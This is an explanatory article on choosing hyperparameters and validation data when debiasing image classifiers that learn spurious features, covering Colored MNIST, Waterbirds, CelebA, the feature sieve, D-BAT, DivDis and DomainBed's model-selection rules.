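# Using out-of-distribution validation data to choose hyperparameters and features when debiasing a classifier

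## The problem: models that use the wrong feature, and validation data that cannot show it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or X-ray scans, into a fixed set of classes. A learning algorithm builds it from labeled examples, and the classifier may use anything in those examples that predicts the label. In photographs of cows, that can be the shape of the animal or the grass under it. Debiasing means training or selecting a classifier so that it does not rely on the grass. Most debiasing methods have settings that someone has to choose, usually by measuring accuracy on held-back data of the same kind as the training data. This tends to select a classifier that still relies on the grass. One remedy is to choose the settings using a small set of checked examples in which cows stand on beaches and roads.

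### Training, validation and test data

Developers normally divide their labelled data into three parts, which the EU's AI Act defines. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data are used to fit a system's learnable parameters, validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune its "non-learnable parameters and its learning process", and testing data to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market.

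In a network that recognises birds, the learnable parameters are the numerical weights that training adjusts. The non-learnable ones, called hyperparameters, include the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the strength of a penalty on large weights, and the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, before training stops. In model selection, a developer trains one model with each of several combinations of hyperparameters, measures every model's accuracy on the validation set, and keeps the most accurate. The developer does not use the test set for this, because a score that helped to choose a model is no longer an independent estimate of how good that model is.

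The standard way to train each candidate is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss $\ell$ that grows as a prediction gets worse, ERM looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average loss,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Every example counts equally, so a pattern that helps on 95 out of 100 images can improve average performance even if it causes errors on the other five.

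All of this assumes that future inputs will be in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same distribution as the training data. Data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). The usual random split shuffles the data before dividing them, so the validation and test sets meet this assumption by construction. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers introduce this shuffling and that it does not occur in nature. Its example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST carefully mixed the writers across the training and test sets.

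### Spurious features and groups

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape, because it had learned to classify by position.

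A classifier can solve the original task with at least three rules: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). Testing on in-distribution images cannot show which rule it uses. Here shape is the intended feature and position is a spurious one, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not after the shift. People decide which feature is intended and which is spurious based on what they want the classifier for, because the images alone don't determine this.

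The same thing happens with data that wasn't designed to cause it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in scans from several hospitals and surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Each hospital is a domain, a source of data with its own distribution. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) defines domain generalisation as training on several domains in order to do well on one from which no data were available.

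To measure reliance on a spurious feature, researchers sort examples into groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) defines an example's group as the pair of its class label and a second label for the suspect feature, such as whether a watermark is present. The study treats one suspect feature at a time but notes that several may be active at once. Any method built on groups is limited to the biases somebody has thought of.

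A conflicting example is one where the spurious feature points to the wrong label, such as a cow on a road. Conflicting examples are rare in biased data, so average accuracy hides a model's errors on them. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical dataset in which 98% of the images show cows on grass. A model that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass can score 98% on average and 0% on cows on roads. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, reveals this failure.

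The standard test case is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (about 1.2%) show a waterbird on land, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose little more than a point of average accuracy. After ERM training, their network's test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The problem persists, and *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, August 2026) still starts from a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% on the same benchmark.

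Each group's share of the data differs between training and use. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) describes spurious correlation roughly as a shift in which the birds and backgrounds stay the same but the share of each combination changes.

Sagawa and colleagues also tested a debiasing method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). ERM minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas group DRO minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender, group DRO's results depended heavily on one hyperparameter, the penalty on large weights. With the default penalty of 0.0001, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as ERM. With a penalty of 0.1, it reached 86.7%, but average accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.5%. These are test-set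 figures, but a large validation set with the same mix of groups should rank the two models the same way. A developer who chose by average accuracy would then keep the default, even though its worst-group accuracy is more than 45 points lower.

### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST, a synthetic dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues built from the MNIST handwritten digits, is the clearest example of why this happens. It has only two useful features, and we know exactly how reliable each one is.

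1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
3. Colour the image according to the *final* label, red for 1 and green for 0, but use the wrong colour with a probability that depends on the domain: 20% in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain.

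Colour therefore agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first training domain, 90% in the second, and 10% in the test domain. For example, a handwritten 3 starts with label 0 and has a 25% chance of being switched to label 1. If its label is switched, it is red 90% of the time in the second training domain and 10% of the time in the test domain.

The digit's shape is the intended feature and colour the spurious one. A model that reads shapes perfectly scores 75% in every domain, because the label flips in step 2 are random. Colour follows the label after the flips, so a model that uses only colour scores higher in both training domains, at 80% and 90%. The pooled column below assumes that each training domain contributes the same number of validation examples, so the colour model scores (80 + 90) / 2 = 85%.

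| Model | First training domain | Second training domain | Pooled validation data | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The colour model scores ten points higher on the pooled validation data, so model selection returns it, but it is wrong nine times out of ten in the test domain.

Validation on the pooled data would not favour a model that uses both colour and shape over one that uses colour alone. Colour is right and shape is wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of all examples, while shape is right and colour is wrong in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25%. So when the two disagree, colour is right about 65% of the time, and the best policy is to follow colour always. A model that does this ignores the digit and has an expected accuracy of 85%, the highest any model can achieve on these data.

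Real networks score close to the calculated accuracies. Arjovsky and colleagues' ERM model scored 87.4% in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. The training score was measured on images the model had trained on, so the excess over 85% is presumably memorisation. The test score suggests that the model made some use of shape. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected ERM models by training-domain validation accuracy, the selected models scored 10.0% in the test domain. The shape rule can be learned, since an ERM model given the digits only in greyscale scored 73.5% in the training domains and 73.0% in the test domain.

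Debiasing does not by itself solve the selection problem. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues were testing, adds a penalty meant to discourage features whose relation to the label varies between training domains. Its results have been mixed, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that its practical form can fail even on very simple problems. On Colored MNIST, however, it reached 70.8% accuracy in the training domains and 66.9% in the test domain, making it a far better digit classifier than the ERM model. But the strength of the penalty is a hyperparameter, and at zero the method is identical to ERM. Anyone who chooses the strength by accuracy on the training domains will compare about 71% with about 85% and set the penalty to zero.

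Collecting more validation data of the same kind does not help either. With 100 examples, the standard error on the colour model's 85% is about 3.6 points, so the shape model could occasionally score higher by chance. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is about 0.4 points, and the wrong choice is practically certain. A larger sample reduces sampling error, but the ten-point gap is a real property of the distribution the examples came from. Geirhos and colleagues likewise argue that shortcuts do not disappear when a training dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

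Worst-group accuracy would reverse the ranking. The colour model gets every conflicting example wrong, so it scores 0% on its worst group, while the shape model scores about 75% on all four groups. But to measure worst-group accuracy, somebody has to know that colour is the problem and label the validation images accordingly. Even that would fail on the stars-and-moons data, because the training distribution contains no conflicting examples.

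### Training on shifted examples, or only choosing with them

Suppose a developer has some examples in which the bias is broken, such as a few hundred images from the Colored MNIST test domain. They may be vetted data, meaning that people have checked both the labels and the absence of the known bias. The obvious use is to train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, unless somebody restricts access to the test-domain data in a research benchmark, one could simply train on it with supervised learning. If the developer does this, every weight in the network can adjust to those particular images.

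The other use is to keep the examples out of training and only score finished candidates with them. Each candidate gets one score, the highest-scoring candidate is selected, and the weights are never updated on individual images. With twenty candidates, the examples can only determine which of the twenty is selected.

Much debiasing work already depends on labelled examples of this kind, including some methods that train without group labels. Just Train Twice, one such method described by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, trains a first model for a few epochs, collects the examples it gets wrong, and then trains a second model from scratch with those examples weighted more heavily. The number of epochs and the extra weight are hyperparameters, however, and Kumar notes that researchers typically use group-labelled validation data to pick the epoch at which to intervene. *Mitigating Spurious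 Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) follows Sagawa and colleagues in choosing both hyperparameters and stopping time by the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use the term oracle selection for cases where the validation data follow the test distribution. They do not accept it as a valid way to run a benchmark, and they ask researchers to flag any result that used it.

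Choosing hyperparameters starts to resemble training when the search covers enough candidates. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that any parameter of a model could be regarded as a hyperparameter, and they conclude that selecting hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model.

- May a developer use a few examples from the shifted distribution to choose a model, and still say that the model copes with the shift?
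- What does it cost to do so, in examples that people must find, label and check, and in accuracy on the data that made up the original distribution?
- When does choosing become tuning to the test? A model can win because it happens to suit the particular validation images, or because it suits one kind of shift and no other. Colored MNIST allows an extreme case of the latter: a model that read the colours backwards would score 90% in the test domain, 15 points above a perfect reader of shapes, without looking at a single digit.

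## How validation data decide which feature the chosen model uses

When a developer uses shifted examples only to score finished models, switching from a classifier that relies on colour to one that relies on shape requires training to produce at least one candidate that relies on shape. The validation set also has to contain enough examples where colour and shape indicate different labels, so that this candidate scores higher than those that rely on colour.

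### The point at which the ranking flips

On Colored MNIST, "enough" is an exact number. Let $c$ be the share of validation examples in which the colour points to the wrong label. The colour model is wrong on exactly those examples, so it scores $1 - c$. The shape model scores 75% whatever $c$ is. The shape model comes out ahead when

$$0.75 > 1 - c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad c > 0.25.$$

In the pooled training domains $c$ is 15%, and the colour model scores ten points higher. If the developer adds images from the test domain, where $c$ is 90%, so that they make up a share $m$ of the validation set, then $c = 0.15 + 0.75m$ for the whole set. The colour model loses its lead when $c$ passes 25%, which happens when $m$ reaches about 13%. With 10% of shifted images, the developer would still choose the colour model, by 77.5% to 75%. Scoring the shifted images separately keeps the other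 images from masking their effect.

There is also an upper limit on $c$, because a model that uses the colours in reverse scores $c$ and so beats the shape model once $c$ exceeds 75%. Validation therefore selects the shape model only when $c$ is between 25% and 75%. The safest value is 50%, where the shape model leads both colour models by 25 points. A developer can reach 50% by colouring the validation images at random, so that colour carries no information about the label. In the test domain of Colored MNIST, $c$ is 90%, so validating on images from that domain would select a reversed-colour model if the candidates included one.

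The lower threshold also depends on the accuracy of the best shape model. If that accuracy is $a$, the threshold is $c = 1 - a$, so a shape model with 65% accuracy is chosen only when more than 35% of the validation examples are conflicting. If both features predict the label perfectly in the training data, colour and shape tie at 100% on ordinary validation data, and a single conflicting example breaks the tie. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes this situation with the $\varepsilon$-optimal set, which contains every function whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$, these functions make nearly identical predictions on that distribution, so held-out data from it can't be used to choose between them. In the paper's example, the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, and one labelled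 photograph of a cow in a desert is enough to distinguish an animal classifier from a background classifier.

### Why the candidates tend to use the same feature

The calculation assumes that at least one candidate model uses shape, but a hyperparameter search may well produce twenty models that all use colour.

Neural networks have a simplicity bias, a tendency to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label and to ignore more complex features that predict it equally well. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) use Shah and colleagues' definition, under which a feature is simpler if its best possible accuracy can be reached with fewer linear pieces in the decision boundary. Color is simpler than vehicle type in this sense, because separating cars from trucks takes many more linear pieces than the one needed to separate red from green.

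Shah and colleagues tested the bias in 2020 with a dataset called MNIST-CIFAR. Each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph from CIFAR, a collection of small colour pictures. A 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to predict the label. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that none of the trained networks used the CIFAR half, and swapping the photograph for another left their predictions unchanged. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles made no difference.

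Teney and colleagues made the test harder by putting four blocks in each image, from MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. All four blocks predicted the label during training. They trained 32 networks that differed only in their random seed, and scored them on four test sets, each with only one block that still predicted the label. The table gives the accuracy of the best of the 32 networks on each test set, averaged over five repetitions. Chance is 50%. The last row uses a training penalty that encourages the models to differ from one another.

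| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this block predicts the label | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| All blocks predict, 32 random seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| All blocks predict, 32 models with a diversity penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

The first row shows that the network can learn every block when training requires it. The second row shows that the models from all 32 seeds use the same feature, so there is effectively only one candidate to choose from. These are oracle figures because Teney and colleagues picked the best model on the test set, so even a perfect validation set could not have found a model among the 32 that uses the SVHN block. Adding dropout, a common regulariser, raised the best accuracy on the three neglected blocks to at most about 55%.

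Researchers are still working out why training behaves this way. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as data compression, where the goal is to minimise the length of the model's description plus the length of the labels encoded with the model's help. A complex feature takes more bits to describe, so using it reduces the total only if it saves even more bits on the labels. If it needs $K$ more bits than the shortcut and saves $s$ bits per example, the switch comes at roughly $K/s$ examples. The theory therefore predicts that more training data can move a network from a shortcut to a complex feature, and networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark made this switch. The theory is also consistent with the earlier point that larger datasets fail to remove shortcuts. On MNIST-CIFAR, the photograph saves no further bits on the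 labels once the model uses the digit. On Colored MNIST, colour is both simpler and more predictive than shape, so more data never make it worthwhile to switch to shape.

Other explanations are based on how fast a network learns each feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that, in linear networks, features shared by larger clusters of training examples converge faster and still influence the output more after convergence. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that, in image tasks where the useful information is fine texture, networks learn from a few coarse, low-frequency components even though the many high-frequency ones predict better.

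### The feature sieve

One way to get different candidates is to give training a setting that controls which features survive. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, do this with a method they call SIFER. It rests on the assumption that a network computes simple features in its early layers, from where they spread upwards and crowd out complex ones. Training alternates between finding such features and erasing them:

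1. The main network trains on the labels in the ordinary way.
2. A small auxiliary network, attached to one of the main network's intermediate layers, learns to predict the same labels from that layer's output. Its errors do not feed back into the main network, so it can only use features that are already there.
3. After a fixed number of training batches, the auxiliary network's weights freeze. A "forgetting loss" on its output now adjusts the main network's layers below the attachment point, and only those.
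4. Ordinary training resumes, and the upper layers have to work with whatever features remain.

The forgetting loss compares the auxiliary network's prediction with a uniform guess. For $n$ classes, with $\hat{y}_k$ the probability it gives to class $k$,

$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \hat{y}_k.$$

With two classes, the loss is 2.31 when the auxiliary network gives one class a probability of 99%, and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the network gives each class 50%. Because the auxiliary network is frozen, training can lower the loss only by changing the early layers until the auxiliary network can no longer tell the classes apart from those layers' output.

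The method is given no information that colour is the unwanted feature, so what it erases depends on its hyperparameters. Tiwari and Shenoy tried three attachment points in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, and auxiliary networks of depth 1 to 9. A shallow auxiliary network near the input can detect only simple features, while a deeper or later one also detects, and so erases, more complex ones. The weight on the forgetting loss, between 0.1 and 100, sets how thoroughly the features are removed, and the interval between forgetting steps ranged from 10 to 90 batches. Choosing the settings with the highest validation accuracy is therefore, in effect, choosing which features to remove. Tiwari and Shenoy argue that the result should at least match ordinary training on the validation data, because the search includes the option of not forgetting at all, but this holds only approximately,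 since the lowest weight they list is 0.1.

They checked the mechanism on MNIST-CIFAR by freezing a trained network and fitting a linear classifier to each layer's output to see what information it contained. After ordinary training, the early layers contained some information about the photograph, but the later ones contained less. With the sieve, the digit became harder to read from the early layers and the photograph became easier to read from the later ones.

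### Steering the sieve with validation data

Tiwari and Shenoy then tested whether the validation set alone could determine which feature the model uses. They used MNIST-CIFAR and a dataset they call CMNIST, which differs from the Colored MNIST described earlier. CMNIST contains only the digits 0 and 1, every 0 is red and every 1 is green, and there is no label noise, so colour and digit both predict the label perfectly.

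The training data stayed the same. For each wanted feature, the researchers built a validation set in which the other feature was random ($c$ = 50%) and chose all hyperparameters by accuracy on that set. They did the same for ERM. They meant the setup to imitate a developer who has a small amount of vetted data but cannot relabel or alter the whole training set. The paper abbreviates its two test conditions as SR and CR, presumably for "simple feature randomised" and "complex feature randomised", and the table below follows that reading.

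| Dataset and wanted feature | Sieve, other feature random | ERM, other feature random | Sieve, wanted feature random | ERM, wanted feature random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST, digit | 99.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 92.2% |
| CMNIST, colour | 99.6% | 96.3% | 52.4% | 49.2% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, photograph | 62.4% | 58.1% | 48.9% | 100% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, digit | 99.8% | 100% | 47.2% | 49.2% |

A model that uses the wanted feature should score high when the other feature is random and about 50% when the wanted feature is random. On CMNIST, the sieve does both, whichever feature the researchers wanted. Changing only the validation set switched the chosen model from using the digit to using colour. ERM used colour with both validation sets and scored 57.0% when the digit was the only useful information. The validation data could not change which feature ERM used because its candidate models hardly differed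 in the features they used.

The result in the third row is much weaker. With the photograph as the wanted feature, the sieve's 62.4% is only about four points above ERM, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points over repeated runs. Its score of 48.9% when only the digit was informative shows that the selected model had stopped using the digit, but it had not learned much about cars and trucks. The photographs are not too hard for a network, since Lee and colleagues exceeded 75% on the same pairing with a different training method. The validation set could therefore be used to rule out models that relied on the digit, but the search had apparently produced no model that classified the photographs well.

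This is also an easy test of steering, because the validation and test sets break the correlation in the same way. It shows that a developer can choose between two known features, but not how the chosen model would perform with a third.

### Changing the validation distribution

The sieve experiment compares two validation sets at opposite extremes. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, varied the distribution gradually, for seven debiasing methods and ordinary training. Instead of collecting new images, they reweighted the groups in the existing validation set. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the data and the model's accuracy on it is $\mathrm{Acc}_g$, its score is

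$$\mathrm{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_{g} p_g^{\alpha}\, \mathrm{Acc}_g}{\sum_{g} p_g^{\alpha}}.$$

This metric is ordinary average accuracy on data with the training bias when $\alpha = 1$, and it weights every group equally when $\alpha = 0$. Negative values of $\alpha$ give the rare groups more weight than the common ones, and values above 1 exaggerate the training bias.

Suppose two groups have shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Model A scores 95% on the large group and 40% on the small one, while model B scores 85% and 75%.

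| $\alpha$ | Weight of the small group | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 94.3% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 89.5% | 84.0% |
| 0.57 | 22% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| 0 | 50% | 67.5% | 80.0% |
| −1 | 90% | 45.5% | 76.0% |

A leads by 10 points on the large group and B leads by 35 on the small one, so they tie when the large group has 3.5 times the weight of the small one. The large group has nine times the weight in the training data, so the tie occurs when $9^{\alpha} = 3.5$, which gives $\alpha \approx 0.57$. The developer prefers B whenever the small group has more than 22% of the weight, even if the groups are not balanced. On Colored MNIST, where the shares are 85% and 15%, the same calculation gives a switch from colour to shape at $\alpha \approx 0.63$, where conflicting examples have 25% of the weight.

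Unlike using new data, reweighting requires a group label on every validation example and cannot give weight to a group that is missing from the set.

For each method, Shrestha and colleagues trained nine candidate models, combining three learning rates with three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They then selected a model at each of seven values of $\alpha$, from −1 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and measured its test accuracy. On CelebA, the rarest group is blond men, who make up 0.86% of the training images. Three methods were most sensitive to $\alpha$ on this group, including group DRO, which gives rare groups more weight in the loss, and RUBi, which adjusts the loss according to how easily the bias alone predicts each label. All three depended heavily on the distribution used for selection, even though they use group or bias labels during training.

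The accuracy of Learning from Failure, which needs no such labels, varied a lot on both the rare group and the common ones. The method first trains a deliberately biased network, then gives more weight to the examples that network gets wrong. One hyperparameter controls how strongly the biased network amplifies the bias. At its original default of 0.7, Shrestha and colleagues measured 86% accuracy on blond men and low accuracy on everyone else. They had to lower it to 0.1 to get the best balanced result.

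The results of invariant risk minimisation and an adversarial method called Learning Not to Learn hardly changed with $\alpha$, but neither method improved on ordinary training. With all groups weighted equally, they scored 79.8% and 79.2%, against 80.3% for ordinary training and 88.5% for group DRO. Low sensitivity to the validation data can mean that all nine candidates are equally biased. The spread on CelebA comes from single training runs, so some of it may be due to the random seed.

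The second dataset, Biased MNIST, is a digit task with seven spurious features, including background colour, texture and the shapes next to the digit. One combination of learning rate and weight decay worked best for every method, and six of the seven debiasing methods did worse than ordinary training. These two settings can shift the balance between groups on CelebA, but they are so general that there is little reason to expect them to separate the digit from seven spurious features.

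### Training candidates to disagree

A more direct approach is to make diversity part of the training objective. Teney and colleagues train a collection of classifiers on top of a shared feature extractor. They train each classifier to fit the training labels and penalise pairs that respond to the same changes in the input. They measure this overlap by the dot product of the classifiers' input gradients, which show how each output would change if the features changed slightly. With this penalty, the 32 models in the last row of the collage table together covered all four blocks, and most specialised in one.

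The training data in that experiment contain no hint about which block matters. Teney and colleagues argue that this information is indispensable, but that a developer can supply it when choosing a model, for instance with a small OOD validation set. The benefit is smaller on natural images. They used PACS, which contains the same object classes as photographs, sketches, cartoons and art paintings, and held out the paintings. The best of 64 models reached 86.8% with the penalty and 85.7% without. They then tested the models chosen on the paintings on VLCS, a different collection of photographs, to see how well they detected horses and people. The area under the curve was 79.7 out of 100 with the penalty and 74.6 without, so the advantage did not come only from picking a model that happened to suit the paintings.

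Two methods from 2022 use unlabelled images from the shifted distribution to decide where the models should differ. D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced, trains a first model normally and then a second one that must fit the same training data while contradicting the first on the unlabelled images. For two classes, the penalty on an unlabelled image is

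$$-\log\left(p_1^{(0)} p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)} p_2^{(0)}\right),$$

where $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. If both models are 90% sure of the same class, the penalty is 1.71. If they are 90% sure of opposite classes, it is 0.20. A second model that reads the background like the first cannot achieve this while also fitting the training labels, so it has to find something else.

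DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains several output layers, or heads, on one shared network. One loss term pushes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled images towards statistical independence instead of opposition. Lee and colleagues chose independence because a head that always outputs the reverse of another disagrees with it everywhere but still uses the same feature, like the backwards colour reader. A second term keeps each head from giving every image the same class.

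After training, the developer labels a few of the shifted images and keeps the head that classifies them most accurately. DivDis picks the images on which the heads disagree most, because an image that all heads classify alike does not help the developer choose between them. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default for two heads, and on MNIST-CIFAR one label was enough. Choosing the images on which a single model is least certain is a common way to reduce labelling, but it works badly here. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows why with a toy problem. A model that has learned the spurious feature is confidently wrong on the conflicting examples, so selecting by uncertainty misses them.

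The clearest test of the two-step account uses a modified Waterbirds in which every waterbird in the training images has a water background and every landbird has a land background. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis, using two heads, with an ordinary ensemble of two models. Both methods used labelled target images to select one of their two candidates, so the difference in results comes from the candidates themselves. Worst-group accuracy was 82.4% for DivDis and 36.0% for the ensemble. In the same setting, DivDis with 4 labelled target images beat two methods that trained on 128, though it had also seen the unlabelled target images during training. The margin was smaller when the shift was less artificial. On tumour images from a hospital that had supplied no labelled training data, DivDis scored 90.4%, against 86.7% for the best of the five other methods that used unlabelled images.

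The selection score matters less for DivDis than for its competitors on the original Waterbirds. Lee and colleagues compare published results for Just Train Twice, the reweighting method described earlier, under two ways of choosing hyperparameters. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when researchers selected by worst-group accuracy and 62.5% when they selected by average accuracy. For DivDis, the figures were 85.6% and 81.0%. On CelebA, DivDis scored 55.0% both ways, while Just Train Twice scored 81.1% and 40.6%. DivDis is therefore attractive when group labels are unavailable, but a developer who has them would do much better with Just Train Twice on CelebA.

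### Where deliberate diversity fails

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, examined D-BAT and DivDis under the assumption that selection always returns the best model available. Any failure in their experiments therefore means that training did not produce the right candidate. They regard producing candidates as the critical stage, because no amount of labelling makes it possible to select a model that training never produced.

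Benoit and colleagues found that the performance of D-BAT and DivDis depends heavily on the spurious ratio of the unlabelled data, the share of examples on which the spurious feature gives the right answer ($1 - c$ in the notation above). D-BAT works best at a ratio of 0, because it trains a second model to contradict the first everywhere, and the correct model does so only if the spurious feature is always wrong. DivDis works best at 0.5, where the correct model agrees with the spurious one half the time, as two independent predictions would. Away from these values, accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR fell by up to 30 points. A developer who has not labelled the shifted data does not know the ratio, so it is hard to tell in advance which method suits the data.

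The choice of network also matters. The second-best combination of architecture and pretraining scored up to 20 points lower than the best on the modified Waterbirds and on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in several visual styles. No combination was best on both datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large general image benchmark, did not help to choose one, and the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy did badly in all the tests.

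Training more candidates did not make up for a poor choice of network. With its second-best network on the modified Waterbirds, D-BAT's best model scored 57.1% whether it trained two candidates or five, while DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. Models can disagree in many ways, and almost all of them are unrelated to birds. Benoit and colleagues also prove that a large set of models can meet the diversity requirement without containing a useful one. For a shifted dataset of $N$ examples and two classes, there are always $2N - 1$ models of which no two agree on more than half the examples and none beats random guessing.

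Teney and colleagues did see gains from larger collections. Averaged over the four blocks of their collages, the best models scored 73.7% with 8 candidates and 78.5% with 96. Their images contained four features, each needing its own model, whereas the modified Waterbirds has only two that matter. Extra candidates seem to help when there are still features to find that the network can learn.

Which network works better also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues ran D-BAT on a CIFAR-10 task with two architectures and two sets of unlabelled data, keeping the labelled training data fixed. With the first set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% accuracy and a ResNet-18 only 56.7%. With the second, the fully connected network fell to 55.4% and the ResNet-18 rose to 77.0%. A developer who changes the architecture therefore cannot assume that the same unlabelled data will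 still produce a good candidate.

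## Choosing where the validation data come from

Even when training has produced a good candidate, a developer needs suitable validation data to find it. The data can come from four sources, listed from least to most close to the target (the data the model will be used on): all the training domains pooled together, each training domain held out in turn, a separate domain, or the target itself. Each choice depends on an assumption about how the target differs from the training data, and developers can rarely test that assumption beforehand.

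Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared all of these except the separate domain, using their software testbed DomainBed. It included nine algorithms (ERM and eight alternatives, such as invariant risk minimisation, or IRM) and seven image datasets, each with several domains. They held out each domain in turn for testing and trained on the others. For each algorithm and held-out domain, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings, and every selection rule chose from the same 20. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

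Colored MNIST shows most clearly what each rule does. In the earlier examples, the test domain was always the one with 90% wrong colours. DomainBed also tests on the other two domains and averages all three results to get its overall figure for the dataset. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Wrong colours in test domain | Wrong colours in the two training domains | ERM, pooled | ERM, held out in turn | ERM, target sample | IRM, pooled | IRM, held out in turn | IRM, target sample |
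|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% and 90% | 72.7 | 46.0 | 72.3 | 72.0 | 49.3 | 72.7 |
| 20% | 10% and 90% | 73.2 | 46.6 | 73.1 | 73.2 | 49.5 | 72.8 |
| 90% | 10% and 20% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 65.2 |
| Average | | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |

### Pooled training domains

The simplest rule is to set aside part of each training domain, pool these parts, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that training and test examples follow similar distributions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite a result by Ben-David and colleagues that bounds the error on a new domain by the error on the training domains plus a measure of how far the distributions diverge. When the divergence is large, a low error on the training domains guarantees little about the error on the new domain.

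Pooling works on Colored MNIST when the test domain has 10% or 20% wrong colours. One of the two training domains then has mostly reversed colours, so 55% or 50% of the pooled examples, respectively, are wrongly coloured. Both figures are within the 25% to 75% range where validation selects the shape model. The training data have the same mixture, so training favours shape too. When the test domain has 90% wrong colours, pooling selects colour, as described earlier.

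Pooling validation data from the training domains fails when those domains all share a bias that the target lacks. Adding domains helps only if they differ in that respect. If ten hospitals all use portable scanners for their sickest patients, pooling their scans protects against learning scanner type as a shortcut no better than using one hospital's scans.

### Each training domain held out in turn

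Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation simulates testing on a new domain. With $k$ training domains, the developer trains $k$ models with the same hyperparameters, leaving out a different domain each time, and tests each model on the domain left out. The average of the $k$ accuracies is the score for that hyperparameter setting. The developer then uses the best setting to train a final model on all $k$ domains.

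This approach assumes that the training domains and the target all come from one distribution over domains. That is reasonable if, say, the training hospitals are a random sample of the hospitals that will use the model. It is wrong if the target differs from the training domains in a way that those domains do not differ from one another.

Colored MNIST with a test domain of 90% wrong colours is an example of the second case. A model trained on the domain with 10% wrong colours learns to use colour and scores 80% on the other training domain. A model trained on that other domain scores 90% on the first. The average is 85%, the same as the colour model's score on the pooled data, so validation still favours a model that uses colour over one that uses shape.

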